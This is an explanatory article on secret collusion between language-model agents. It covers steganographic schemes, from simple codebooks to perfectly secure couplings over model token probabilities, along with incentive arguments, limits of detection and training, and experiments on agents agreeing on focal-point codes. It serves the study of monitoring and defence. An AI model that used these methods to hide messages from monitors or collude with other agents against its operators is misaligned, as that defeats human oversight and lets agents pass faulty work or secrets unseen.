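# Hidden messages between language-model agents and what they do to monitoring

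## What secret collusion is and what a monitor is supposed to catch

Secret collusion between AI agents is a new case of the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate prison cells may write to each other, but the warden's people carry every letter, and the warden lets a letter through only if he can read everything in it. He expects them to plan an escape, so they have to plan it in letters that look harmless to him, hiding a second message inside the first. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, give the usual penalty, which is solitary confinement for both prisoners if the warden finds any enciphered text. They also explain that the problem arose when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles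 but not their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly transmit more information than the treaty allowed. The work was classified, and Simmons used the prison story to interest academic researchers in it.

In software, agents take the place of the prisoners. An agent here is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that acts over several steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and exchanges messages with other agents. A company might run one agent that writes code and another that reviews it. Their messages correspond to the prisoners' letters, and a monitor takes the warden's role. The monitor is a person or program that watches the agents for forbidden behaviour by reading their messages, following their actions or examining the activity inside the models. Like the warden, the company has a reason to let the messages through,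 because the agents cannot do their joint work without them.

The analogy is imperfect because Simmons's prisoners know each other and share a purpose before they are jailed, while two agents may not. Whether such agents would ever coordinate covertly without being told to is a question for experiments.

### Collusion, steganography and covert channels

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) gave the problem its first formal treatment for large language models. It defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. Suppose the operator instructs the reviewing agent to judge code on its merits. If the writing agent offers to trade favours ("pass my patch and I will pass yours") and the reviewer agrees, the two have colluded, and anyone who opens the log can see it. In secret collusion, the agents also hide that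 they are coordinating. They strike the same bargain through the wording of ordinary review comments, so that the monitor does not notice it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that economists and lawyers generally treat secrecy as part of the definition of collusion. Keeping secrecy separate is more useful for thinking about monitors, because a monitor can catch open collusion by reading the agents' messages but may miss secret collusion even after reading them.

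Steganography makes the concealment possible by hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text, called the cover text, so that its presence goes unnoticed. The sender and receiver share a code, unknown to the monitor, that links the wording of the cover text to the hidden meaning. For instance, if two phrasings of a remark are equally natural, the choice between them can carry the answer to one yes-or-no question.

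Motwani and colleagues state the requirement formally. If *m* is the hidden message and *m̂* is the receiver's reconstruction of it, the monitor must be unable to detect the transmission, and the mutual information *I*(*m*; *m̂*) must be greater than zero. Mutual information measures how much the reconstruction reduces uncertainty about the original; at zero, the receiver does no better than guessing. The threshold is low enough that a channel that gets one bit across in fifty messages, with errors, still counts as steganography, although it may be useless for planning.

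Anderson and Petitcolas also borrow from cryptography the assumption that the warden knows the hiding method, so the prisoners' safety rests entirely on a secret key they already share. For agents, this means assuming that the operator knows every hiding technique and lacks only the shared key. Real monitors often know less than that. A scheme that evades detection even under this assumption is a serious one, while a scheme that relies on an unknown technique may stop working as soon as somebody thinks of it.

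A covert channel is any way of passing information through something that exists for another purpose. The term comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considered how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it sent none of the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed several possible leaks. The program might write to a file that its owner can open, encode data in the bill for its services, or vary how hard it works the machine so that another program could read the signal from the machine's performance. He called only the last kind "covert", because it uses something that was never meant to carry information, and classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel. Later usage is looser and counts a hidden message in agent text as one covert channel among several. Agents that write files, call tools and vary how long they take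 over a task can also use most of Lampson's other channels, which a monitor that reads only their messages does not cover.

Lampson also noticed that when a program leaks, it generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly produces wrong outputs that the customer can complain about. This difference applies directly to monitors.

### Encryption, tacit collusion and encoded reasoning

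Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its meaning. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a British police force that learned that enciphering its radio traffic was not enough, because criminals could detect encrypted signals nearby and react to them without understanding them. An agent that sends its partner a block of unreadable characters can be detected in the same way. The operator can enforce a ban on text that the monitor cannot read, because such text is easy to spot. Motwani and colleagues therefore allow the agents in their model to encrypt messages provided that the monitor can decrypt them. A similar ban does not work against steganography, because the monitor would first have to find the text that contains hidden messages.

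Tacit collusion is coordination without any message. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting programs widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across markets with any competition. They consider this strong evidence that the programs had adapted their pricing to collude. The evidence comes entirely from prices, not from intercepted messages. Motwani and colleagues also cite experiments in which simple learning programs came to collude without a communication channel. Monitoring messages cannot detect this kind of collusion, and competition authorities look at outcomes instead.

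Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may blur for AI systems. Two agents' decisions can become correlated because one agent influenced the other through a message, or because a common process produced both decisions. For example, two copies of one model may make the same choice in the same situation without communicating. An investigator who finds coordinated behaviour but no suspicious message therefore can't conclude that the agents exchanged a hidden one.

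Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a single model could in principle encode part of that reasoning so that a human reader misses it. Roger and Greenblatt took an early step towards measuring the abilities this would require. The sender and receiver are then the same model, so this is not collusion in the ordinary sense. But the hiding techniques overlap a good deal, so results on encoded reasoning bear on what agents could hide in messages to each other.

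### Kinds of monitor

A monitor's access determines what it can catch. Motwani and colleagues distinguish monitors by whether they can only observe or can also intervene, and whether they see only the messages or also the agents' internal state.

The simplest monitor reads the agents' messages. It doesn't have to decode anything, since the warden wins as soon as he can tell that a letter carries a hidden message. But in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove that even a reader who knows exactly how often an honest sender would produce each message may be unable to tell a leaking sender from an honest one, because the reader never learns which private record lay behind each message.

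A more powerful monitor can also rewrite messages or insert its own. In 1586, for example, the English secret police forged a postscript to a letter from Mary, Queen of Scots, asking her chief conspirator for the names of the would-be assassins, and obtained them. Anderson and Petitcolas also tell of a postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased" and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change had destroyed whatever message the exact word carried, and the puzzled reply exposed the correspondents. Simmons's warden is also active. He allowed the letters partly because he hoped to pass off a forgery as genuine, so the prisoners insisted on a way to authenticate what they received. Much of the later work, including that of Pandey and colleagues, considers only a warden who reads the messages.

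A monitor that changes messages can stop hidden communication without ever learning whether there was any. Anderson and Petitcolas compare the prisoners' problem with the copyright marking of films and recordings, where everyone may know that the mark is there and a pirate succeeds by making it useless. A monitor that rewords every message can do the same to a hidden message.

The last kind of access is to the agent itself. A monitor with this access can inspect the agent's internal state while it works, and in the formal model of Motwani and colleagues it can also simulate the agent to see how it would respond. Simmons's warden could not inspect the prisoners' minds. An operator who runs a model on its own machines can have this access, but one who rents a model through a provider's interface usually sees only the text going in and coming out.

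### Why hiding can pay

Motwani and colleagues offer an argument for why agents might conceal their coordination. They write an agent's objective as *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is its main goal, such as increasing the value of an investment portfolio, and *h* is the conditions on how it reaches that goal, such as committing no fraud. A group of agents can work honestly, collude openly, or collude in secret.

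The argument makes two assumptions. Collusion serves the main goal, and hidden collusion serves it as well as open collusion does:

*g*(secret) = *g*(open) > *g*(honest).

The conditions lower the score only when the monitor detects the collusion:

*h*(secret) = *h*(honest) > *h*(open).

Adding the two lines shows that secret collusion outscores honest work by the whole gain from colluding, and outscores open collusion by the whole penalty. Motwani and colleagues also rank honest work above open collusion. That step needs something more than the two assumptions, namely a penalty larger than the gain. Take a gain of 4 and a penalty of 6:

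| Behaviour | Main goal *g* | Conditions *h* | Objective *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret collusion | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Honest work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Open collusion | 14 | −6 | 8 |

With a penalty of 3, open collusion would score 11 and honest work would come last. Secret collusion stays on top in either case.

The example assumes a monitor that never detects hidden collusion. If the monitor instead detects it with probability *p*, secret collusion averages 14 − 6*p*, which still exceeds 10 as long as *p* is below two thirds. Monitors also accuse honest agents. If honest agents receive the same penalty with probability *q*, honest work averages 10 − 6*q*, and secret collusion still scores higher whenever *p* − *q* is smaller than the gain from colluding divided by the penalty. A monitor that flags colluding and honest agents equally often therefore doesn't change the incentive to collude, however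 many alarms it raises. A heavier penalty can make up for a low detection rate, but not for a rate of zero. With a penalty of 60, a detection rate of 10% and no false alarms, secret collusion averages 8, less than the 10 for honest work.

The assumption that hiding messages has no drawbacks also favors the colluders. Motwani and colleagues themselves observe that steganography generally reduces how much information a channel can carry, so agents that coordinate in secret may coordinate worse than agents that do it openly.

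Secret collusion could arise without any intent to deceive. Motwani and colleagues stress that it could happen simply because training optimises an objective that its designers specified badly. If training rewards a high *J*, it favours whichever behaviour scores highest, whether or not the model plans to fool its monitor. They concede that real objectives do not split neatly into a goal and conditions, and that developers often convey them indirectly, through human ratings of a model's behaviour. If anything, this makes the problem harder, because raters can mark down only what they notice.

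A ranking of scores isn't enough to predict whether agents will secretly collude. The agents must also be able to hide messages from the monitor in question, and they must discover the tactic through training or their own reasoning.

### Checking the parts and checking the whole

Engineers who build ordinary automation from many programs routinely test each program before joining them. This works well when each program passes on only what its specification lists. Agents that exchange free text can pass on much more, and several recent works argue, for more general reasons, that testing agents one at a time misses some of the danger.

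*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents may reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. Suppose that sending customer records out of a company requires both access to the records and permission to send files outside. If one agent has the access and another has the permission, each passes a check for whether it could leak the records alone, but together they can leak them. An analysis that links capabilities two at a time cannot represent even the smallest example, which needs only three capabilities and one such joint requirement. The proof shows that checking agents separately does not guarantee that they are safe together, but it does not estimate how often real combinations go wrong.

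Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, use the theory of computation to reach a similar conclusion, that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. They also show that no algorithm can decide, for every agent with access to a general-purpose computer, whether it will run a given dangerous program or an equivalent one. These are worst-case results about all possible agents, and an operator may find it easier to check a few particular ones.

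In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks between two models. A capable model that tends to refuse malicious requests did the difficult but innocent parts, and a weaker model that is less likely to refuse did the easy but malicious parts. Together they produced vulnerable code and hacking scripts at much higher rates than either model alone. An outside adversary coordinated the models in that experiment, but under secret collusion the agents would coordinate themselves, using hidden messages to do so even while a monitor read their communications. Harm can come from a combination of actions that the agent was authorized to take individually, as Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, so permission checks on single steps offer little protection.

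The practical advice is therefore to test the whole system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents together in a sandbox, in the configuration the operator plans to deploy, for enough rounds that failures can emerge and spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises deployers to test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. This advice is sound, but a system test catches only collusion that affects the results it measures. Collusion on petrol prices, for example, raises margins, which somebody can measure. But if one agent secretly passes a private fact to another and both still finish their assigned work, nothing the test records may change.

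The gap matters most where one AI system checks another. Hammond and colleagues note that many proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on the systems not cooperating with each other. Suppose the reviewing agent, tested alone, catches nine faulty patches in ten. If the writing agent can mark the patches it wants approved, and the reviewer approves whatever is marked, the reviewer catches none of the marked faulty patches. It would still catch nine in ten in a new test on unmarked patches.

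## How much can be hidden without trace

A monitor can rarely prove anything from a single message, because an honest agent might have written the same words. It has to check whether the agent's messages as a whole fit the pattern of honest ones. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats this as a statistical test of whether a text is innocent or contains a hidden message, and uses that test to define how secure a hiding scheme is.

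### Cachin's definition

Let *C*(*x*) be the probability that an honest sender writes the text *x*, and *S*(*x*) the probability that a sender who is hiding messages writes it. The relative entropy between the two is

*D*(*C*‖*S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂ [*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A scheme is secure to degree ε if its relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. The definition assumes a monitor that only reads, and that knows exactly how often honest agents write each text.

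Suppose that honest agents open their replies with "Thanks" half the time and "Thank you" the other half. An agent that hides messages in this choice ends up writing "Thanks" 60% of the time. The relative entropy is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits per message.

The only evidence is how often "Thanks" appears, so the monitor's best test is to count it and raise an alarm above some threshold. If the messages are independent of each other, the test performs as follows:

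| Messages read | Alarm if "Thanks" opens | Honest agents flagged | Hiding agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | that message | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | more than 55 | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 | more than 550 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A monitor that learns almost nothing from one message can detect the hidden communication from a thousand, because relative entropy adds up over independent messages. A scheme with a small ε is therefore safe only for a short correspondence.

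ε limits every test, including tests nobody has thought of. Any test reduces a text to alarm or no alarm, which can't increase the relative entropy. So a monitor that never accuses an honest agent must miss a share of at least 2^(−ε) of the agents that hide messages, or at least 98% when ε is 0.029 bits.

At zero, the monitor flags agents that hide messages and honest agents equally often, whatever method it uses and however many messages it reads. No penalty then deters collusion, as the earlier calculation of incentives showed.

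A choice can carry a message and still come out exactly half and half if the agents share a secret. Suppose both hold the same secret list of coin flips, and the sender reverses its yes-or-no answer whenever the next flip is heads. The resulting answers are half yes and half no even if the true answer is nearly always yes, so a choice of wording that follows them looks like a coin flip. The receiver uses the list to recover the true answers. Cryptographers call such a list a one-time pad because each flip can be used for only one bit of message.

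### A monitor with limited computing power

A one-time pad has to be as long as everything the agents will ever hide. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) gives a weaker definition of security that lets the agents use a short key. The definition is based on a game in which the monitor first samples any amount of innocent traffic, then picks messages to be hidden and gives them to a box. The box either hides the messages in text or ignores them and returns innocent text, and the monitor has to say which it did. The monitor's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "hiding" when the box is hiding the messages and how often it does so when the box is not.

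A scheme is secure in this sense if the advantage of every monitor with a realistic amount of computing time becomes negligible as the key gets longer. "Negligible" means that for a key of *k* bits, the advantage eventually drops below 1/*k*, 1/*k*², 1/*k*³ and every higher power of 1/*k*. Even though the game gives the monitor the messages, the monitor still cannot tell whether the text contains them.

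The short key works because a cryptographic generator can stretch it into a long stream of bits that looks random. A monitor with unlimited computing power could break the scheme by trying every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years. The same search is useless against a true one-time pad, because for every message of the right length, there is a possible pad that turns the text into that message.

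Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. A general statistical detector for hidden messages would therefore also break ordinary encryption.

The proof has conditions that matter for agents. The channel must be varied enough that every possible version of a block has a probability below one half. A single reply that is equally likely to be "Thanks" or "Thank you" just fails this test, but two consecutive replies treated as one block pass, since each of the four combinations has a probability of a quarter. The scheme hides only about one bit per block, before any allowance for errors. The sender also needs a perfect source of innocent samples that it can rewind and draw from again independently.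 Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions, because a person asked for a second, independent version of a letter still remembers the first.

A monitor may also alter messages. Some hiding schemes survive if the monitor can make only limited changes, though the most general one is apparently impractical, according to its creators. If the monitor can make unlimited changes, no scheme survives, because it can replace every message with a fresh innocent one.

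### Why language models fit the theory

For most of the field's history, proofs of perfect security applied to artificial sources, because nobody could write down the probability of every letter a prisoner might send. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, noted that the few perfect schemes then known carried a vanishing amount of information per symbol. They proved that much better rates were possible, but their basic setting assumed that symbols were drawn independently of each other, unlike the words in a sentence. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended perfect schemes to sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

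A language model makes it much easier to hide a message without trace. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The distribution is therefore known exactly, and nobody expects the random draws to be predictable even in honest use. A sender can use scrambled message bits to make these draws. If each token is still chosen with the probability the model computed, the text has the same distribution as the model's ordinary output.

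Keeping the probabilities right is the hard part, and Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, showed what it requires. Suppose now that honest agents write "Thanks" three quarters of the time. A scrambled bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so letting it choose the wording directly would give half and half, which the monitor would eventually notice. The sender needs a joint table of bits and wordings whose totals are right in both directions. Mathematicians call such a table a coupling:

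| | "Thanks" | "Thank you" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bit is 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

A receiver who sees "Thank you" knows that the bit is 1, but one who sees "Thanks" knows only that 0 is twice as likely as 1. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling.

Some couplings carry more than others. If *X* is the scrambled message and *S* the text, then the information that gets across is

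*I*(*X*; *S*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*S*) − *H*(*X*, *S*),

where *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term is fixed by the message, and perfect security fixes the second at the entropy of innocent text. The sender can only reduce the third, the entropy of the joint table, so the best perfectly secure scheme is the coupling with the least entropy. Here the terms are 1 + 0.81 − 1.5, which gives about 0.31 bits per reply. A table in which bit and wording are independent would be just as secure, with a joint entropy of 1.81, and would carry nothing.

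The formula also implies that a perfectly secure scheme can't hide more bits in a text than the text's entropy. A reply with 64 equally likely versions can carry at most 6 hidden bits, and a model that always picks its most likely token can't hide any in its token choices. Processing text in longer blocks brings the rate closer to this limit. In *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the source's entropy as the blocks get longer.

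Finding the least-entropy coupling exactly is computationally hard, but approximations within one bit of the optimum are fast. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues applied one repeatedly along a text. They hid random 80-bit strings in the output of GPT-2 (an early language model), a speech model and an image model. The measured divergence from innocent output was no larger than rounding error. Three earlier methods, which don't guarantee perfect security, diverged by many orders of magnitude more on realistic sources. In its largest setting, the perfectly secure method also needed less output than they did to carry the same string.

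The paper's figure of 225 kilobytes for the capacity of 30 seconds of synthetic voicemail looks wrong. At the stated 0.35 bits of entropy per sample and 24,000 samples a second, the ceiling is 252,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, so a figure of 225 kilobits would fit.

The method has practical drawbacks. The tests with GPT-2 used only the most likely tokens, just 40 of them in one version. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) accepts the proof of perfect security but judges the method too slow for a model's full vocabulary, and notes that it makes some decoding errors. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had kept errors below one bit in a million by sending more text. At their largest setting, the method took about ten times as long as running GPT-2 itself. Cachin's definition does not cover that delay when applied to the text alone. Hopper and colleagues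 include each message's timing in the channel, so under their definition a monitor could notice that an agent had become slow.

A more basic limitation is that these experiments define innocent text as text the model would produce from an opening that sender and receiver both know. Two working agents usually have different instructions and have read different files, so they would compute different probabilities for the same sentence, and the receiver would decode nonsense. They could agree to compute probabilities using only the context they share, but then the sender's messages would not reflect what it alone has read, whereas an honest agent's would. A monitor that knew the sender's full context could look for this difference.

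Monitors have trouble applying Cachin's definition because they lack a reliable sample of innocent text for comparison. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for the reasoning that models write down, collecting such a sample requires knowing which texts are innocent, which is what the monitor is trying to find out. Normal text also varies a great deal between models and training methods. A scheme that is far from perfect in Cachin's sense may therefore go unnoticed.

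### What the agents must share and be able to do

Motwani and colleagues compare three classes of scheme in two tables, one showing what both parties must know and the other what a model must be able to do. The table below combines them and adds the strength of each class's guarantee.

| Class of scheme | Guarantee | Both parties must know | A model must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying an existing text | None; relies on the monitor's weaknesses | The set of symbols, and the rules for encoding and decoding | None of the special abilities listed |
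| Computational (Hopper and colleagues) | Holds against monitors with limited computing power | The same, plus the sampling temperature and either public keys or a shared random-number generator | Sample from its own output distribution; encrypt or generate pseudorandom numbers |
| Information-theoretic (Cachin) | Holds against any monitor that only reads | The same as for modification, plus the sampling temperature and a one-time pad | Sample from its own output distribution; work out its own token probabilities; store the pad; compute an approximate least-entropy coupling |

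The sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Both parties need to know it because it changes every probability in the calculation.

Schemes with stronger secrecy guarantees require more of the agents. Agents that hide a message by modifying a text need little more than an agreed rule, but perfect secrecy requires a long shared secret and arithmetic that language models do badly without tools. An operator therefore has more ways to disrupt the stronger schemes, such as withholding tools that do the arithmetic or controlling where agents can store the secret.

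Withholding randomness is less promising. Motwani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large network can produce random-looking numbers without any outside source, provided that its inputs are unusual enough. Its early layers could compute a cryptographic hash of the input (a scrambling function with an unpredictable output), and its later layers could use the result in place of a random number. The proof establishes that a network could contain such a circuit, but not whether ordinary training would ever build one. A monitor that can run the same model on the same input can also compute the number, so the number can't replace a pad.

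### Whether training can remove hidden messages

If detection fails, the operator might try to train the agent until its outputs no longer reveal the forbidden information. Motwani and colleagues argue that this is generally intractable when the agents' shared knowledge is large or unknown, even if the operator knows exactly which secret the agent would pass on.

Let *m* be the secret, *u* the agent's outputs and *K* the knowledge it shares with the receiver. The receiver uses *K* to read *u*, so the relevant quantity is *I*(*m*; *u* | *K*), the information that *u* gives about *m* to someone who already has *K*. The obvious training objective is to push the mutual information *I*(*m*; *u*) down to zero, which can leave *I*(*m*; *u* | *K*) high. If *m* and *K* are independent, *I*(*m*; *u* | *K*) is at least as large as *I*(*m*; *u*), and the difference can be as large as the whole secret.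 For example, if *m* is one random bit encrypted with a one-time pad that the receiver shares, *I*(*m*; *u*) is zero and *I*(*m*; *u* | *K*) is one bit, so the training objective is fully met even though the receiver can recover the whole secret.

The operator could try to estimate the second quantity instead, but that requires *K*. Guessing *K* is impractical, since even a 100-bit pad has about 10³⁰ possible values. Public-key encryption makes the problem harder, because anyone can lock a message with the receiver's published key but only the receiver's private key unlocks it. The operator may then know everything the two agents have in common and still be unable to read the message. The information is still present in the text, since the locked message and the public key together determine the original, but the operator has no feasible way to compute it, so any practical estimate comes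 out near zero.

The argument depends heavily on the shared secret changing from one message to the next. If the agents instead used a fixed code in which "Thanks" always meant yes, then over many training runs with different secrets the operator would see "Thanks" whenever the answer was yes. *I*(*m*; *u*) would be large, and ordinary training could reduce it. Reusing a single pad has the same weakness. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that training against simple codebooks would fail, and these are the codes that require the fewest abilities and that a model is most likely to find by chance.

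The proof also assumes that the agents have already learned perfectly secure steganography and hold a pad or keys. It does not estimate how likely training is to produce such agents. The assumption that *m* and *K* are independent is a smaller problem. If the receiver already knows part of the secret, the inequality can fail, but then there is less to pass on.

Finally, the theorem covers only one kind of remedy, training on measured information in the agent's outputs. Motwani and colleagues give no formal lower bound on the work any training method would need. An operator could train agents to write in a fixed form that leaves almost no choice of wording, which would shrink the channel whatever pad they held. But the agents would lose flexibility, which is usually the reason for using language models. Motwani and colleagues also prove that a monitor with an explicit record of everything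 an agent knows could detect steganography, but a model's knowledge is spread through its parameters and nobody can yet extract it.

### From theorems to agents

These results show what a suitable pair of correspondents could achieve, but not that a language model can carry out such a scheme unaided. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents with realistic tools can already build working schemes of the undetectable kind, and that the main obstacle is now agreement between the agents. The monitor in that study sees the agents' messages but none of their tool use. A monitor that also reads the code an agent runs has much more evidence to work with. When the University of Oxford announced the work of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, it similarly warned human users that someone might simply find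 the steganography app on their phone.

The theorems also assume that the parties share a key. In the model that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use, the parties receive the key over a secure channel before they start, but two agents whose operator controls all their communication have no obvious secure channel. Public keys relax this requirement. Hopper and colleagues show that one of their schemes works with public keys, and Backes and Cachin, in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, developed a model of public-key steganography for opponents who interfere with the messages. Even then, the sender needs the right public key, and both sides need to use the same scheme and settings.

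Cachin's definition covers only the text of a message, so the receiver's behaviour may still reveal that something was hidden in it. Suppose one agent secretly tells another that a company is about to announce a loss. The message may match innocent text exactly, but it is useful only if the second agent acts on it, for example by selling the company's shares. Anwar and colleagues therefore try to detect hidden content by looking at what the receiver does after reading a message.

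## How two agents come to share a code

Two agents can each invent a workable code and still fail to communicate because their codes differ. Suppose there are four possible secrets and four harmless sentences. There are 24 ways to pair each secret with its own sentence. If each agent picks one of the 24 at random, the receiver names the right secret a quarter of the time on average, the same as if it guessed without reading the message. To do better, the agents need a reason to settle on the same pairing. They may have agreed on it in advance, each may expect the other to choose it, or they may learn it from what has worked between them before, and the way they come to share the code also determines who else can read it.

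### Agreeing in advance

Motwani and colleagues illustrate prior agreement with an agent that passes confidential investment information to a human user. In one version, they use a codebook that gives ordinary words a second meaning. The model already knows the codebook, and something in the conversation prompts the model to use it. People can easily decode such a message, and statistical tests can detect it. In the other version, the agent and the user share a one-time pad, and no test on the text can detect the message.

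Two agents under one operator need a chance to agree on a code. If one proposes a code in a monitored message, the proposal reveals the plan. The codebook or pad would have to reach both by some other route, such as a file that both can open, instructions that an outsider has tampered with, or a conversation from before monitoring began. An operator can inspect or close each of these routes. If prior agreement were the only source of a code, operators could prevent much secret collusion by carefully controlling what agents read.

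In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could come to share a code with no codebook, no example of a code, no memory of each other and no unmonitored channel. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Others included its sibling models Terra and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

### Measuring agreement

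A pair of agents may fail to communicate because the sender's messages carry no information, or because they carry information that the receiver misreads. Dineen and colleagues use two quantities to tell these failures apart. Let there be *K* equally likely secret states. Let *S*(*m*|*s*) be the probability that the sender chooses message *m* when the state is *s*, and *R*(*s*|*m*) the probability that the receiver guesses *s* when it reads *m*. The accuracy that the pair attains is

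*J* = (1/*K*) Σ *S*(*m*|*s*) *R*(*s*|*m*),

where the sum runs over all states and messages. (This *J* has nothing to do with the agent's objective in the earlier argument about incentives.) The accuracy that an ideal receiver could attain is

*V* = (1/*K*) Σ max *S*(*m*|*s*),

where the sum runs over messages and the maximum over states. The ideal receiver knows the sender's habits exactly, and for each message it guesses the state that most often leads to it. No real receiver can beat it, so *J* is never larger than *V*.

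Take a sender that uses one sentence for two of the four states. It sends sentence A in states 0 and 1, B in state 2, C in state 3, and never sends D. Its receiver reads A as state 0 but has B and C the wrong way round:

| Sentence | States in which the sender uses it | Largest *S*(*m*\|*s*) | Receiver's guess | States guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | none |
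| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | none |
| D | none | 0 | – | none |

The third column adds up to 3, so *V* = 3/4 = 0.75. An ideal receiver is wrong in only one of the two states that share sentence A. The actual receiver is right in one state out of four, so *J* = 0.25, the same as blind guessing. An operator who measured leakage by the receiver's success would conclude that there was none, although anyone who knew the sender's habits could identify the secret three times in four.

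In one set of games, the sender's wording distinguished the states before the receiver had learned to interpret it. Dineen and colleagues worked out from the sender's final messages which sentence stood for which state, then used that key to decode the messages from round four. Decoding with this key was more accurate than the receiver had been at the time, by about 10 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 18). Logs of an apparently failed conversation may therefore still contain secret information that can be decoded.

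### What agents expect of each other

Suppose two people who cannot talk must each pick 100, 143 or 278, and they win if they pick the same number. Each has good reason to choose 100, because each can expect the other to notice that it is round. Economists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point, and Thomas Schelling made such reasoning famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Focal points should be especially strong between language models, because two copies of one model have learned from identical text, and models from different companies have learned from much the same books and websites.

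Dineen and colleagues measured how strong these expectations are for the model Sol. They asked fresh copies of Sol, each acting as sender or receiver, to match four values with four sentences. The copies could not communicate and were told to choose whatever the other participant would most likely choose. The researchers then had a new copy of Sol read messages from a sender that followed a fixed code. In some games this was the code the earlier copies had favoured, and in others it was a code picked to conflict with their expectations. Guessing among the four values would be right 25% of the time.

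| Subject of the sentences | Agreement between separate copies | Receiver's accuracy before play, favoured code | Receiver's accuracy before play, conflicting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Time of day | 82% | 97% | 0% |
| Compass directions | 100% | 59% | 19% |
| Result of an inspection | 65% | 25% | 31% |

In the weather sentences, the sender and the receiver both numbered the sky conditions from 1 for clear to 4 for stormy, so a receiver could read every value without ever having exchanged a message with its partner. When the code contradicted this numbering, the receiver's expectation led it to misread every value, but feedback on its guesses corrected this by round eight.

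A focal point can weaken when the setting changes. Separate copies agreed completely on the compass sentences, but the receiver got only 59% right at the start of a game. The two tasks had different instructions. In the game, the receiver knew that the sender had committed to some fixed code and that 24 rounds lay ahead, which may have made an arbitrary code seem more likely. The inspection sentences are near-synonyms with no natural order, and the receivers' accuracy on them started at about chance.

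This kind of agreement also held with larger sets of messages. When Dineen and colleagues combined time of day, weather and elevation into 64 sentences, separate copies of Sol agreed 91% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. They also gave pairs of Sol agents 64 meaningless strings of eight letters. The pairs read 91% of values correctly before they had exchanged anything, although this figure comes from only four games. Alphabetical order is an obvious way to match the strings to values. Picking out one item among 64 takes six bits, so agents relying on expectations alone can convey more in one message than the four-state games require.

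An unexpected code on this scale was much harder to learn. When the sender shifted the natural order by half the list, receivers reached 69% with 16 sentences after 24 rounds, but only 3% with 64. In the 64-sentence game, the sender used only 24 of the sentences, and the receivers kept applying the natural order to sentences that had not yet come up.

All these tests measure whether agents can agree on a common code when they are told to aim for one, signalling is allowed, and they don't have to get past a monitor. Dineen and colleagues also cite two results that suggest models can converge. Separately prompted models built compatible visual vocabularies in one study and selected similar hiding schemes in another, by Rippin and colleagues.

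A focal code has no secret key, so it offers little protection against a monitor that looks for it. If one copy of Sol interprets clear skies as 1, another copy monitoring for such a code will probably do the same. The messages stay hidden only as long as the monitor does not treat mentions of the weather as a possible code.

### Messages hidden in pictures

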